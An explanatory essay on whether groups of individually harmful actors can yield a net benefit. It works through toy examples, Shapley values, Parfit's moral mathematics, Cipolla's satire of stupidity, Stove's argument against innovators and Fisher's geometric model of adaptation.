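# Can many individually harmful actors produce a collective benefit? The argument that most possible actions do harm

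## The argument and the words it uses

The argument that most possible actions do harm concerns large groups whose members are bad at choosing what to do. It starts from the claim that almost any situation offers many more ways to make things worse than better. Someone who cannot tell them apart will therefore tend to do harm, and a million such people will do a lot of harm. If that is right, the size of a population is no reason to expect good from it.

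The opposing view is much older. Aristotle wrote in *Politics* that many ordinary people together may be better than the few good, much as a feast with many contributors beats a dinner that one person pays for. He reasoned that each member brings some share of virtue and prudence. The physician Bernard Mandeville went further in *The Grumbling Hive*, a 1705 poem about a colony of cheating bees: "The worst of all the Multitude / Did something for the Common Good." Both writers attached conditions. Aristotle doubted that the principle held for every body of men, and required that the people be "not utterly degraded". Mandeville wrote that vice is beneficial when it is "by Justice lopt and bound". In everyday use, people tend to drop these conditions and assume that enough people, of whatever quality, will produce a gain.

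### The five steps

In full, the argument against that idea runs:

1. Most of the actions open to an actor would lower total welfare.
2. Actors of low intelligence do not reliably tell good actions from bad ones.
3. So each such actor has a negative expected effect.
4. The effects of many actors add up.
5. So a population of such actors does net harm, and more harm as it grows.

(The philosopher David Stove argued for something close to step 1 in Commentary in 1987, with social innovations in mind.)

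A kitchen example can help define several of these words. A pot of soup for ten people is simmering next to ten unlabelled jars. One jar holds the salt that the soup needs, and the other nine hold things such as sugar, soap powder and birdseed. A visitor who has never cooked wanders in.

The visitor's *action space* is the set of actions open to the visitor, whether or not anyone would choose them. Here the visitor can add a spoonful from one of the ten jars or walk away, which makes eleven actions. The *baseline* is the point of comparison for an action's result, here the soup as it would have been if the visitor had done nothing. *Total welfare* is the sum of everyone's gains and losses, including the visitor's. Suppose that adding salt raises the diners' combined welfare by 5 points, that adding from any other jar lowers it by 2, and that the visitor neither gains nor loses.

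*Expected effect* is an average. The expected utility of an act, as Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, defines it, is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The expected effect of an actor extends the same averaging to the choice of act. If the actor takes action $a$ with probability $p(a)$, and $a$ changes total welfare by $v(a)$ on average, then the expected effect is

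$$E=\sum_a p(a)\,v(a).$$

A *random actor* picks from the action space without regard to consequences. A visitor who picks a jar at random has an expected effect of 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.3. If half of these visitors walk away instead, the average effect is −0.65, which is less harmful but still negative.

The argument works if the salt is worth 5 points, but not if it is worth 30. Nine jars in ten still spoil the soup, so most actions among the jars still do harm, yet the random visitor's expected effect is now 3 − 1.8 = +1.2. Step 1 is about how many actions do harm, whereas step 3 depends on how large the gains and losses are and how often people choose each action. Getting from step 1 to step 3 therefore also requires a premise about the sizes of the gains and losses.

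Step 2 has a similar gap. "Not reliably" can describe many levels of skill between perfect judgement and blind chance. With the original numbers, if sniffing the jars first raises the visitor's chance of finding the salt from one in ten to two in seven (about 29%), the visitor breaks even, since 5 × 2/7 equals 2 × 5/7. A visitor slightly better than that does good on average, but is not a reliable judge of seasoning because they still choose wrongly about seven times in ten.

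Step 4 depends on whether the visitors share a pot. If a hundred random visitors each have their own pot, their expected effects sum to −130. If they all use the same pot, that sum no longer means much, because the first spoonful of soap powder makes the soup inedible and later visitors can do little further harm.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Step 5 tends to combine two different claims. The weak conclusion is that having many actors does not by itself guarantee a gain. The strong conclusion is that a large population of poor choosers does net harm.

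The weak conclusion is that a large population does not guarantee a total gain. One possible case with a large population and no total gain is enough to establish this, and the hundred pots are such a case. It does not matter whether most real actions are harmful or how people actually choose. To refute the conclusion, someone would have to show that the average contribution is always positive, or that something about groups always corrects for bad contributions. Neither Aristotle nor Mandeville tried to show this, so both can accept the weak conclusion.

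Among enough people, somebody is almost certain to do something good, but that doesn't guarantee a gain in the total unless somebody can keep the good contributions and discard the rest. With a hundred random visitors, the chance that at least one of them finds the salt is $1-0.9^{100}$, or about 99.997%, but about ninety of the pots will still be worse than before.

The strong conclusion is about the world, and it needs a good deal more:

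- The average effect has to be negative under the probabilities with which people really act, which may be far from random.
- The effects have to add up, or at least not combine in a way that reverses the sign.
- There must be no effective *filter*, meaning a process that blocks, discards or reverses actions according to their effects. A cook who made each visitor season a cupful first, and poured back only the cups that tasted better, would turn the same hundred visitors into an asset.

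Where all of this holds, a larger group does more harm, and the harm is more certain. The effect of one random visitor averages −1.3 points with a standard deviation of 2.1, so a single visitor has a one in ten chance of improving the soup. For a hundred visitors who choose independently at separate pots, the expected total is −130 and the standard deviation is only 21, so a net gain would be more than six standard deviations above the expected total. When many visitors choose independently, their total effect is very likely to have the same sign as the average effect, whether that is negative or positive.

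### How the baseline can change the sign

All of these figures use the untouched soup as the baseline. Some other baselines would turn a gain into a loss.

Suppose the soup is about to burn, and the visitor turns off the heat rather late, so that it ends up scorched but edible. Suppose also that the cook was on the way back to the stove, but saw the visitor there and went away again. If the visitor had never come in, the cook would have saved the soup entirely. Turning off the heat is therefore a gain compared with the visitor standing there and doing nothing, but a loss compared with the visitor never coming in.

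To judge whether an act harms someone, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The simpler comparison, between the person's situation before and after the act, fails in a case of Alastair Norcross's that Eggleston (2025) recounts in *Some Acts Really Harm*. A terminally ill patient is suffering more and more, and a doctor gives a treatment that also causes suffering, though less than the illness would have caused without it. The patient is worse off than before, but the doctor has plainly helped. Comparing with what would have happened otherwise is still ambiguous, because "otherwise" can be read in several ways.

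Norcross's main example has a hundred buttons, numbered 0 to 99. Pressing 0 spares a victim all pain, pressing 99 causes almost the maximum, and pressing nothing causes slightly more than that. An agent presses 99. If the baseline is the agent's inactivity, the agent has benefited the victim a little. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, then adds a bystander who would have pressed 0 if the agent had not been there. If the baseline is the agent's absence, the agent has done the victim great harm. Norcross holds that no single baseline is right, and that the word "harm" refers to different alternatives in different conversations. Eggleston defends a fixed baseline (inactivity or absence) and accepts that pressing 99 benefits the victim, but adds that the agent deserves little moral credit for this when a much better button was available.

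They also agree in rejecting a baseline of whatever the actor would most probably have done instead. By that standard, a violent man who chokes somebody has benefited the victim if his next most likely act was something worse. It would also be a very poor baseline for judging a population of blunderers, because each blunder would look harmless compared with the one it replaced.

Custom can set the baseline too. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) compare an outcome with a default level of welfare, and they accept that reasonable people can disagree about the default. One of their examples is a diner who decides not to tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, the natural default includes the tip, so the diner harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, withholding the same sum doesn't harm the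 waiter.

The choice of baseline can make step 1 of the five-step argument trivially true. If the standard is the best available action, every inferior action lowers welfare by comparison, so most possible actions are "harmful" in nearly any situation. But it then follows only that the population falls short of the best it could have done, which is true of almost everyone. For step 5 to mean that the world would be better off without these people's efforts, the baseline for each actor has to be something like doing nothing, and the baseline for the population has to be what would happen if none of its members acted.

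Even when the baseline is settled, a net figure can hide harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures harm against a default action and proves that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between that action and the default. Its example is a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing to the others. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% of patients survive, 30 percentage points more than with no treatment. But the first treatment produces 30 points of benefit and no harm, while the second produces 40 points of benefit and 10 of harm, because half of the patients it kills would have lived untreated. An action is *net harmful* only if its expected benefit minus its expected harm is negative, so the second treatment is not net harmful, although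 it kills people.

### Cipolla's diagram

Any total of this kind mixes what actors do to themselves with what they do to everybody else. The economic historian Carlo Cipolla drew a chart that separates the two in *The Basic Laws of Human Stupidity*, an essay that circulated among friends in 1976. The horizontal axis shows an actor's own gain or loss, and the vertical axis shows the gain or loss to others. The four quadrants represent four types of actor. Perissi and Bardi (2021) explain these types in *The 6th Law of Stupidity*, using dealings in pigs as examples.

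| Type | Self | Others | Example | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | gains | gain | sells a good pig at an honest price | rises |
| Helpless | loses | gain | pays a high price for an old, worthless pig | can go either way |
| Bandit | gains | lose | steals a pig | can go either way |
| Stupid | gains nothing, or loses | lose | kills the owner to steal the pig, then dies with it in a road crash | falls |

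A diagonal line through the centre, from upper left to lower right, settles the two open cases. Gains and losses cancel exactly on this line. Cipolla's "perfect bandit" is on it, because a thief who takes 100 pounds from you and does no other damage moves wealth without changing the total. A bandit who gains more than the victims lose is above the line and adds to total welfare, while one who kills somebody for fifty pounds is far below it. Cipolla thought that most bandits were below the line, and he also put generals who cause vast destruction in return for a medal there. The helpless are above the line if others gain more than the helpless lose, and below it if others gain less.

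People are inconsistent, so Cipolla places each person at the weighted average of all their actions. The chart therefore shows expected effects. The sum of an actor's two coordinates is the actor's average effect on the total, which is negative for everyone below the diagonal. Step 3 therefore places actors of low intelligence below the diagonal, but it doesn't determine which of the three types found there they belong to.

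The essay is a satire. *Cipolla's game* (Kuperman, Bárcenas and Kuperman, 2019), which builds a simulation on the essay's laws, describes Cipolla as "being sarcastic", and Perissi and Bardi call the style "tongue-in-cheek". Cipolla declines to estimate the proportion of stupid people, saying that any number would be too low, and then reports the same proportion among a university's manual workers, its students, its professors and a sample of Nobel laureates. None of this is evidence about how common harmful people are. The diagram is still useful because it is only a method of bookkeeping and does not depend on the satire.

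The point about the laureates shows how Cipolla uses the word "stupid". A stupid person, in this sense, causes losses to others without gaining anything, and may have any level of education. Kuperman and colleagues also note that the label does not refer to cognitive ability. If "actors of low intelligence" in step 2 means stupid people in Cipolla's sense, step 3 follows without further argument, since such people lower total welfare by definition. If the phrase means people who know little or do badly on tests, where they fall on the chart is a question of fact that the definition doesn't settle.

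## Four ways in which an actor can count as harmful

Cipolla's diagram gives each actor a single point, which treats the actor's effect on total welfare as fixed. That works when people act separately, but when their actions interact, the same person can lower total welfare in one group and raise it in another. "Harmful" can then mean at least four things, and whether a group of only harmful actors can produce a gain depends on which meaning we choose.

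| Meaning | An actor is harmful if | Can every member be harmful while the group's total is positive? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful to others | the actor causes losses to other people | Yes |
| Negative standalone effect | the actor would lower the total if no other member were present | Yes, if the members' effects interact |
| Negative marginal effect | the total would rise if this one actor left and the others stayed | Yes, if the members' effects interact |
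| Negative Shapley value | the actor lowers the total on average, over every order in which the group could have assembled | No |

The last three ways are easier to state with some notation. Let $N$ be the whole group, with $n$ members, and let $v(S)$ be the change in total welfare if everyone in a subgroup $S$ acts and no one else does. The baseline is the state in which no member acts, so $v(\varnothing)=0$.

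### Harm to others

Suppose each actor gains 3 points from an action that makes somebody else lose 2. Every actor then harms someone else, but each action raises the total by 1, so ten such actions raise it by 10.

Suppose each actor gains 3 by taking from someone who loses 2. If ten actors take from ten outsiders, the actors gain 30 and the outsiders lose 20. If the ten sit in a ring and each takes from the neighbour on the left, everyone gains 3 and loses 2, so all ten end up better off. Cipolla describes a society of perfect bandits, whose gains equal their victims' losses. He says it would stagnate but suffer no major disaster, and that nobody's position would change if its members acted in regular turns.

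If the figures are reversed, so that each actor gains 2 and somebody else loses 3, ten actions lower the total by 10. We therefore can't tell whether a group raises or lowers the total just from knowing that everyone in it harms others, because we also need to know what the actors gain. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave an everyday case in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus saves some time but delays a thousand other people by two seconds each, or about 33 minutes in total. If everyone's time counts equally, driving is net harmful unless it saves the driver more than that.

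### Negative standalone effect

Two builders start from opposite banks of a river, and each puts up half a footbridge. Half a bridge carries nobody and gets in the way of boats, so either half alone is worth −1. The whole bridge is worth +3. Both builders have a negative standalone effect, and together they produce a gain. Their standalone effects sum to −2, so the other 5 points come from the combination. (Parrondo's games, a pair of losing gambles that win when a player alternates them, are a well-known relative of this case.)

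What a builder adds depends on the other bank. If the far half never appears, the near half is worth −1. If the far half is there, the near half changes the total from −1 to 3, which is worth +4. For a builder who thinks that the other will turn up with probability $p$, the expected effect of building is

$$4p-(1-p)=5p-1,$$

which is positive once $p$ is above one in five. A negative standalone effect is thus a good reason to stay at home only when the other builder is quite unlikely to come.

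### Negative marginal effect

Suppose a lake has $k$ fishing boats, and each catches fish worth $10-k$ points. The total catch is then worth $10k-k^2$ points. Eight boats catch 2 each, or 16 in total, while seven boats would catch 3 each, or 21 in total. The marginal effect of a boat in the fleet of eight is therefore 16 − 21 = −5, because it catches 2 for its owner but lowers the catch of each of the seven others by 1.

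The eight boats are identical, so the total would rise by 5 if any one of them left, regardless of which arrived last. Yet the fleet as a whole produces 16 more than an unfished lake would.

In a fleet of $k$ boats, each boat's marginal effect is $11-2k$, which is positive for fleets of up to five boats and negative for larger ones. The total peaks at 25 with five boats and falls to zero with ten. So in a fleet of six to nine boats, every boat has a negative marginal effect while the total is still positive. The owners have no selfish reason to stop, because the owner of the eighth boat still takes home 2, and a ninth owner would take home 1.

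Marginal effects don't add up to the group's total effect. The eight boats each have a marginal effect of −5, which sums to −40, but removing all eight would lose 16 points, not gain 40. After one boat has left, each of the remaining seven has a marginal effect of −3. After three have left, each of the remaining five has a marginal effect of +1, so sending another home would reduce the catch.

If every member of a group has a negative marginal effect, some smaller group would do better, because removing any one member improves the result. The eight boats produce a gain, but it is 9 points less than five boats would produce.

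### Negative Shapley value

The standalone effect measures an actor's contribution when nobody else is there, and the marginal effect measures it when everybody else is. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a measure that averages over these two situations and everything in between. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explains it by imagining that the members arrive in a random order, with all orders equally likely. Each member changes the total on arrival, and the member's value is the average of that change over all the orders. As a formula, which Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, gives in equivalent notation, the Shapley value of actor $i$ is

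$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})\bigr].$$

The sum runs over every subgroup $S$ that contains $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of members in $S$. The term in square brackets is what $i$ adds by being the last member of $S$ to arrive. The fraction is the proportion of the $n!$ possible orders of arrival in which the other members of $S$ come before $i$ and everyone else comes after.

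The two builders can arrive in only two orders. A builder who arrives first adds −1, and one who arrives second adds +4, so each has a Shapley value of (−1 + 4)/2 = 1.5.

The first of the eight boats to arrive adds 9, and the later ones add 7, 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 and −5, for a total of 16. Each boat is equally likely to arrive at any place in the order, so each has a Shapley value of 16/8 = 2, even though its marginal effect is −5. Shapley finds a similar gap when peasants work a landlord's cornfield. Under pure competition, a peasant's wage equals what one labourer adds when all the others are already at work. The Shapley value also includes what the labourer would add to smaller workforces, and it can be lower or higher than the wage.

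The values of the two builders sum to 3 and those of the eight boats to 16, which are the groups' totals. This always happens. Take any order of arrival and label the members 1 to $n$ in that order. Their contributions are

$$[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)]+[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})]+\dots+[v(N)-v(N\setminus\{n\})].$$

Each term except $v(N)$ and $v(\varnothing)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is $v(N)-v(\varnothing)=v(N)$. Every order gives the same sum, and therefore so does the average over orders:

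$$\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i=v(N).$$

If the total is positive, at least one member must have a positive Shapley value, but others can have negative values. If one actor always adds 5 and another always subtracts 2, their values are 5 and −2, and the total is 3. In a group of a hundred, ninety-nine could have negative values as long as the last member's positive value was larger than their combined negative value.

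This "no" follows from the first of the four requirements Shapley started from. As Serrano lists them, the values must sum to the group's total, members who contribute the same to every subgroup must get the same value, a member who contributes nothing to any subgroup must get zero, and the values for two situations combined must be the sums of the values for each. Shapley proved that only one measure meets all four. Because the values must sum to the total, they can't all be negative when the total is positive, and the same is true of any other way of dividing a total into shares.

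Economists call that first requirement "efficiency". Serrano notes that the name can mislead, because a group sometimes does better when not all of its members work together. For example, the fleet is three boats too big, yet each boat has a positive Shapley value.

### When effects simply add up

Suppose that each actor $i$ changes the total by a fixed amount $e_i$, whoever else is acting. Then

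$$v(S)=\sum_{i\in S}e_i.$$

When effects are purely additive, an actor adds $e_i$ whether it acts alone, joins a full group, or joins at any stage in between, so its standalone effect, marginal effect and Shapley value all equal $e_i$. If every $e_i$ is negative, the group's total effect is negative too, and doubling the number of similar actors doubles the loss.

A group whose members all harm others can still produce a collective benefit, since an actor who harms others by 2 and gains 3 has a standalone effect $e_i$ of +1. But anyone who expects a collective benefit from actors whose standalone effects are negative has to identify an interaction between them, such as the join between the two halves of the bridge.

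Whether effects add up can depend on how many people act. *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft by Parfit (1988), illustrates this with many wounded men suffering from thirst in a desert. Helpers pour pints of water into a cart, and the wounded will share the water equally. Until the cart is full, every pint gives each man one extra drop, and the marginal effect of a pint equals the average effect. Once the cart is full, another pint only makes a pint overflow, so its marginal effect is zero. In other cases the effect of each further act shrinks gradually, and Parfit notes that a single case can go through all these stages as more people act.

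### Parfit's objection to individual shares

When the members of a group are interchangeable, each member's Shapley value is the total divided by the number of members. In a 1984 chapter, Parfit used two rescue cases to argue against treating that share as a guide to action, which he called the "Share-of-the-Total View".

A hundred miners are trapped, and the weight of four people on a platform will raise the lift that saves them. Five people are available, and one of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten other lives alone. If all five stand on the platform, each one's share is twenty lives. Twenty is more than ten, so on the share view the fifth person should join. But four people are enough to raise the lift, so the fifth saves no additional miners by joining, and the ten others die.

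In the other case, only four people are available, the lift needs all of them, and one of them could save fifty lives elsewhere instead. That person's share of the rescue would be twenty-five lives, so on the share view it is better to leave, even though fifty people then survive instead of a hundred.

Parfit's remedy was to compare what would happen if a person acted in one way with what would happen if they acted in another. When the other members of a group have already decided what to do, the difference is the marginal effect of joining. By this measure, each of the four rescuers in the second case gets credit for all hundred lives, so the credits add up to four hundred although only a hundred people were saved. Parfit didn't mind this, since the purpose was to choose an act, not to divide up the credit.

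The objection also applies to the Shapley value, which is 20 lives each for five people on the platform and 25 each for four. *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) examines how Shapley values fare against Parfit's critique and outlines an impossibility theorem for attributing value, similar to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. Every method of attribution is unsatisfactory in some way, so choosing one requires deciding which defects to accept.

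In another of Parfit's cases, two gunmen shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. If we count only the victim's life, each gunman's standalone effect is −1, and so is the effect of the pair. But given the other shot, each gunman's marginal effect is zero. Judging the gunmen by their marginal effects would therefore lead to the absurd conclusion that neither did anything wrong.

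Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if the act by itself harms nobody. His chapter lists looking only at the effects of the particular act as the second of five mistakes. The set needed a limit, because the victim would also have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members would have saved the victim if they had all acted differently.

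*The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) summarises two of the replies from philosophers who disputed this. Frank Jackson argued that consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences, need not avoid the supposed mistake. Eggleston agreed with Parfit that it is a mistake, but argued that Parfit's reasons imply that merely taking part in a group can matter morally, which conflicts with the reasons for rejecting the share view.

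By 1988 Parfit had given up the appeal to sets of acts, writing "I now believe that the mistake was mine". Parfit's draft separates what would be right if one knew all the relevant facts from what is right given what one has reason to believe. A gunman who doesn't know about the other has every reason to expect the shot to kill, and so acts wrongly in the ordinary sense, whatever the other does. If the two planned it together, each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing, and that agreement was wrong. The case is hardest when there was no agreement and each was certain the other would fire. Parfit says that blame in that case may depend on why they fired, such as whether they were obeying orders. This account is simpler than the 1984 one because it needs no rule for deciding who belongs to the group.

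The draft gives shares a limited role, since Parfit accepts them where the average effect equals the marginal effect and uses marginal effects wherever the two differ. For the eight boats, the average effect is +2 and the marginal effect is −5.

Additive harms are easy to overlook when each one is tiny. In Parfit's best-known case, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. No victim can notice the effect of one press, but after a thousand presses every victim is in severe pain. If the presses all have the same effect, each torturer adds a thousandth of a severe pain to each of a thousand people, which adds up to one person's severe pain. Parfit concluded that these torturers act just as wrongly as if each had tortured one victim. A more ordinary example is drivers in Los Angeles who leave their exhaust purifiers broken.

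One objection is that a pain cannot get worse if the sufferer cannot notice any change. Parfit replied that if no single press made the pain worse, and "at least as bad as" carries over from each step to the next, then a thousand presses wouldn't either, which is absurd. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that we shouldn't ignore such harms, including the slight effects of the Chernobyl explosion on large numbers of people, but calls Parfit's three main arguments "highly questionable".

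### Removing members and assigning blame

Someone deciding whether one member should leave needs to know the marginal effect. An authority that licenses the eight boats on the lake should withdraw one licence, because the catch would rise by 5. It then has to recalculate the effect after each withdrawal, and stop at five boats. Marginal effects can be hard to estimate, because they depend on what everyone else does. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, object on practical grounds to relying on them when choosing where to donate.

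Whether to remove everyone depends on how the group's total effect compares with nobody acting. Looking at one member at a time can give the wrong answer. Saving the victim requires stopping both gunmen, since stopping either one alone changes nothing. In the bridge case, the builders may never start, because if neither has begun, either one alone would make things worse, even though both together would make them better. Parfit compares this to standing on the lower of two peaks, where a step by either person leads downhill.

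Step 5 of the argument that most possible actions do harm is a claim about removing everyone. Evidence that each member of a population makes things worse at the margin doesn't establish that claim, because the population may just be too large, like the fleet of eight.

Blame doesn't follow from any of the four measures alone. Harm to others helps to identify who has a complaint, but people can harm others without being able to know that they would. On the view Parfit favours, blame depends on what the agent intended and tried to do, and there is no fixed amount to share out. Each gunman has a Shapley value of −½, but neither deserves only half the blame of a lone murderer. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, considers the separate question of how much force a victim may use against attackers who would each inflict only a small harm.

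Compensation is different, because the payments have to add up to a fixed sum. Suppose the two gunmen owe the victim's family £100,000. If each paid according to his marginal effect, the family would get nothing, and if each paid according to his standalone effect, it would get £200,000. If they paid in proportion to their Shapley values, each would pay £50,000.

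## The argument that most possible actions make things worse

Step 1 is the premise that most of the actions open to an actor would lower total welfare. David Stove's case for it comes from "The Columbus Argument", a 1987 essay in Commentary about a narrower question: whether a society should welcome people who propose new beliefs and new ways of living.

### Stove's reply to Mill

Stove was answering an argument that he named after the line "They all laughed at Christopher Columbus". Its premises are that innovators have nearly always met with hostility and that every improvement in human life has depended on an innovator. Its conclusion is that we should welcome innovators, not merely tolerate them. Stove traced the modern form of this argument to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859).

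He replied that every change for the worse has also depended on an innovator. He argued that there must have been at least as many bad proposals as good ones, so the past gives us at least as much reason to discourage innovators as to encourage them. He thought people missed this because they heard only about the successes. He countered six often-cited heroes (Columbus, Copernicus, Galileo, Bruno, Socrates and Jesus) with six innovators he considered harmful: Lenin, Pol Pot, Marx, Hegel, Robespierre and the Marquis de Sade.

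Stove's modest claim is that bad innovations have been at least as common as good ones. Two lists of six don't show how common either kind is, and he gives no count. But he hardly needs one to make his point against the Columbus argument, because anyone who infers a policy from the good cases alone ignores the bad ones. It is less clear whether equal numbers would justify equal suspicion, since that also depends on the size of the gains and losses.

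Stove then made a much stronger claim. Innovators for the worse have been "always far more numerous", he wrote, and this could not have been otherwise. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Someone who doesn't understand a television set, and changes it while trying to repair or improve it, will almost certainly make it worse. Stove puts the odds at a million to one, because the set is so complex.
2. A large, rich society is far more complex than a television set.
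3. Nobody understands such a society well enough to repair or improve it. There are television repairmen but no society repairmen.
4. So anyone who tries out a new idea for improving society will almost certainly make it worse, if the idea changes anything at all. Here the odds are "something like billions-to-one".

He allows that the idea might work, the way a furious kick might repair a television. He also applies the reasoning to physics and chemistry, where he thinks professional bodies are right to screen out amateurs with theories.

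Stove did not derive the odds from anything, so they are figures of speech. The first step also depends on the condition of the television. Stove includes sets that don't work at all, and a wrong guess inside one of those cannot make the picture worse, although it may make the repair more expensive. The third step is the weakest. Even if nobody understands a whole society, it doesn't follow that nobody knows how to improve any part of it. A baker who opens an hour earlier needs to understand only the customers on one street.

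Stove limits the strong claim. He says the odds are different in the less advanced sciences, and that in sociology and anthropology, which he despised, "almost any innovation would be for the better". This is hard to reconcile with the assertion that bad innovations must always be far more numerous. His argument then supports only a conditional claim, that where existing arrangements are very good, most changes will make them worse. A conservative who wants to use it against a particular reform therefore has to show first that the present arrangements are good, which counting possible changes can't do.

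Mill had already granted much of Stove's point that most new ideas are bad. In the chapter that Stove attacks, Mill writes that few people's experiments would be "likely to be any improvement on established practice" if others adopted them. He valued the freedom to experiment partly for the sake of those few, whom he called "the salt of the earth". He also limited that freedom to what people do at their own risk, and expected trials to show which ways of living were worth copying. So Mill and Stove disagree less about how many new ideas are bad than about what happens to the bad ones. Robespierre and Pol Pot imposed theirs on whole countries, which Mill's rule forbids. Stove answered that Mill's writings helped the revolutionaries whatever Mill intended, but that claim concerns the book's influence and doesn't show a flaw in its reasoning.

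The libertarian writer David Gordon, who praised Stove's argument in The Mises Review's *Sweet Rationality* (2000), noted another limit, which is that the argument counts only against defending liberty by its useful results. Someone who thinks people have a natural right to try new things can accept Stove's odds and still oppose suppressing innovations.

### The many ways to fail

The idea behind this argument is ancient. Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we can fail in many ways but succeed in only one, which makes it easy to miss the mark and difficult to hit it. He connects this with the Pythagoreans' conjecture that evil belongs to the class of the unlimited and good to the class of the limited.

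Aristotle's archer gives less support to step 1 than it may seem. Aristotle's standard is the best possible shot, whereas the baseline in step 1 is doing nothing. An arrow that misses the target usually harms nobody, so most misses are no worse than not shooting.

The biologist Richard Dawkins gives a modern version of the argument in *The Blind Watchmaker*, a 1986 book on evolution. However many ways there are of being alive, Dawkins writes, there are "vastly more ways of being dead, or rather not alive". Throwing a swallow's cells together at random for a billion years would never produce something that flew or kept itself alive in any other way. Dawkins used this to show that chance alone cannot explain living things, as a step towards explaining them by natural selection.

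His example of a bicycle lock helps show that such ratios leave out the starting state. The lock has 4,096 settings, and only 1207 opens it. Suppose the owner wants it open and turns the wheels at random to a different setting. If the lock is shut, one of the 4,095 alternatives opens it and the other 4,094 leave it shut, so no choice does any harm. If the lock is already open, all 4,095 alternatives shut it, so every choice does harm, even though the proportion of settings that work is the same.

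Most alternatives to doing nothing are harmful exactly when doing nothing is better than more than half of them. Step 1 is therefore partly a claim about how good the baseline is. It is very plausible for a swallow in flight, because nearly every rearrangement of the bird's cells would kill it, but it is false for a heap of loose cells.

### Fisher's geometric model

In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher devised a model of adaptation that turns these ideas into a formula. Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, set it out in modern notation. An organism has $n$ traits, such as the length of a limb or the thickness of a shell. Each trait is a number, so the organism is a point in a space of $n$ dimensions. One point in this space is the optimum, and the organism's fitness falls as it gets farther from that point. The organism starts at distance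 $d$ from the optimum. A mutation moves it a distance $r$, with every direction equally likely, and is beneficial if it brings the organism closer to the optimum.

Let $\theta$ be the angle between the step and the straight line to the optimum. The square of the new distance is

$$d^2+r^2-2dr\cos\theta,$$

which is less than $d^2$ only if $\cos\theta$ is greater than $r/2d$. A longer step therefore has to be better aimed. In three dimensions $\cos\theta$ is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so the chance of an improvement is $\tfrac12(1-r/2d)$. For a step one fifth as long as the distance to the optimum, this is 45%.

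With many dimensions, a random step is much less likely to be well aimed, because most directions are nearly at right angles to any given line. The value of $\cos\theta$ then follows, very nearly, a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$. The chance of an improvement becomes

$$P\approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{r\sqrt n}{2d}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $x$. For an organism with 100 traits at distance 1 from the optimum, the formula gives these results:

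| Step length $r$ | $r\sqrt n/2d$ | Chance of improvement | Odds against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1 | about 46% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | about 16% | 5 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 2 | about 2.3% | 43 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 3 | about 0.1% | 740 to 1 |

A random change in this model, however small, is at least as likely to harm as to help, which corresponds to Stove's modest claim.

His strong claim holds only for long enough steps. With 10,000 dimensions, the odds against an improvement reach a million to one when the step is about 9.5% of the distance to the optimum, and a billion to one at about 12%. But a step of 0.1% of that distance still has a 48% chance of helping. Fisher compared a well-adapted organism to a microscope in focus. A large random shift of the lenses will almost certainly blur the image, but a shift much finer than the operator's smallest adjustment has about an even chance of sharpening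 it. If the model is any guide to societies, Stove's odds apply better to a revolution than to the unconventional domestic arrangements he accused Mill of defending.

A step of a given length is less likely to help in a more complex system. A random step of length 0.2, taken at distance 1 from the optimum, has a 45% chance of helping in three dimensions, 16% in a hundred and 0.08% in a thousand. This supports Stove's inference from the television to society, as long as the reformer's steps don't get smaller as the system gets more complex.

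How good the present state is matters just as much. With 100 dimensions, a step of 0.2 has a 46% chance of helping an organism at distance 10 from the optimum, 16% at distance 1 and 2.3% at distance 0.5. At distance 0.1 or less, the step cannot help, because even if perfectly aimed it would overshoot and land at least as far away on the other side. For a population at the optimum, mutations can only be neutral or harmful, as *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals* (2026) explains.

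A good state can stop being good because the optimum can move. Mill made a similar point about customs, which "are made for customary circumstances" and may not suit somebody whose circumstances are different. In Fisher's model, an optimum that moves away makes $d$ larger, so more of the possible steps help. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* finds that more complex organisms adapt in smaller steps when the optimum stays fixed, but in larger steps when it moves.

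What others have just done can also change the proportion of steps that help. Hwang and colleagues describe pairs of mutations that are each beneficial alone but overshoot the optimum together. The same can happen with heating. If a room is 5 degrees too cold and one person turns the heating up by 6 degrees, the room ends up 1 degree too warm, which is an improvement. If two people each do this without noticing the other, it ends up 7 degrees too warm.

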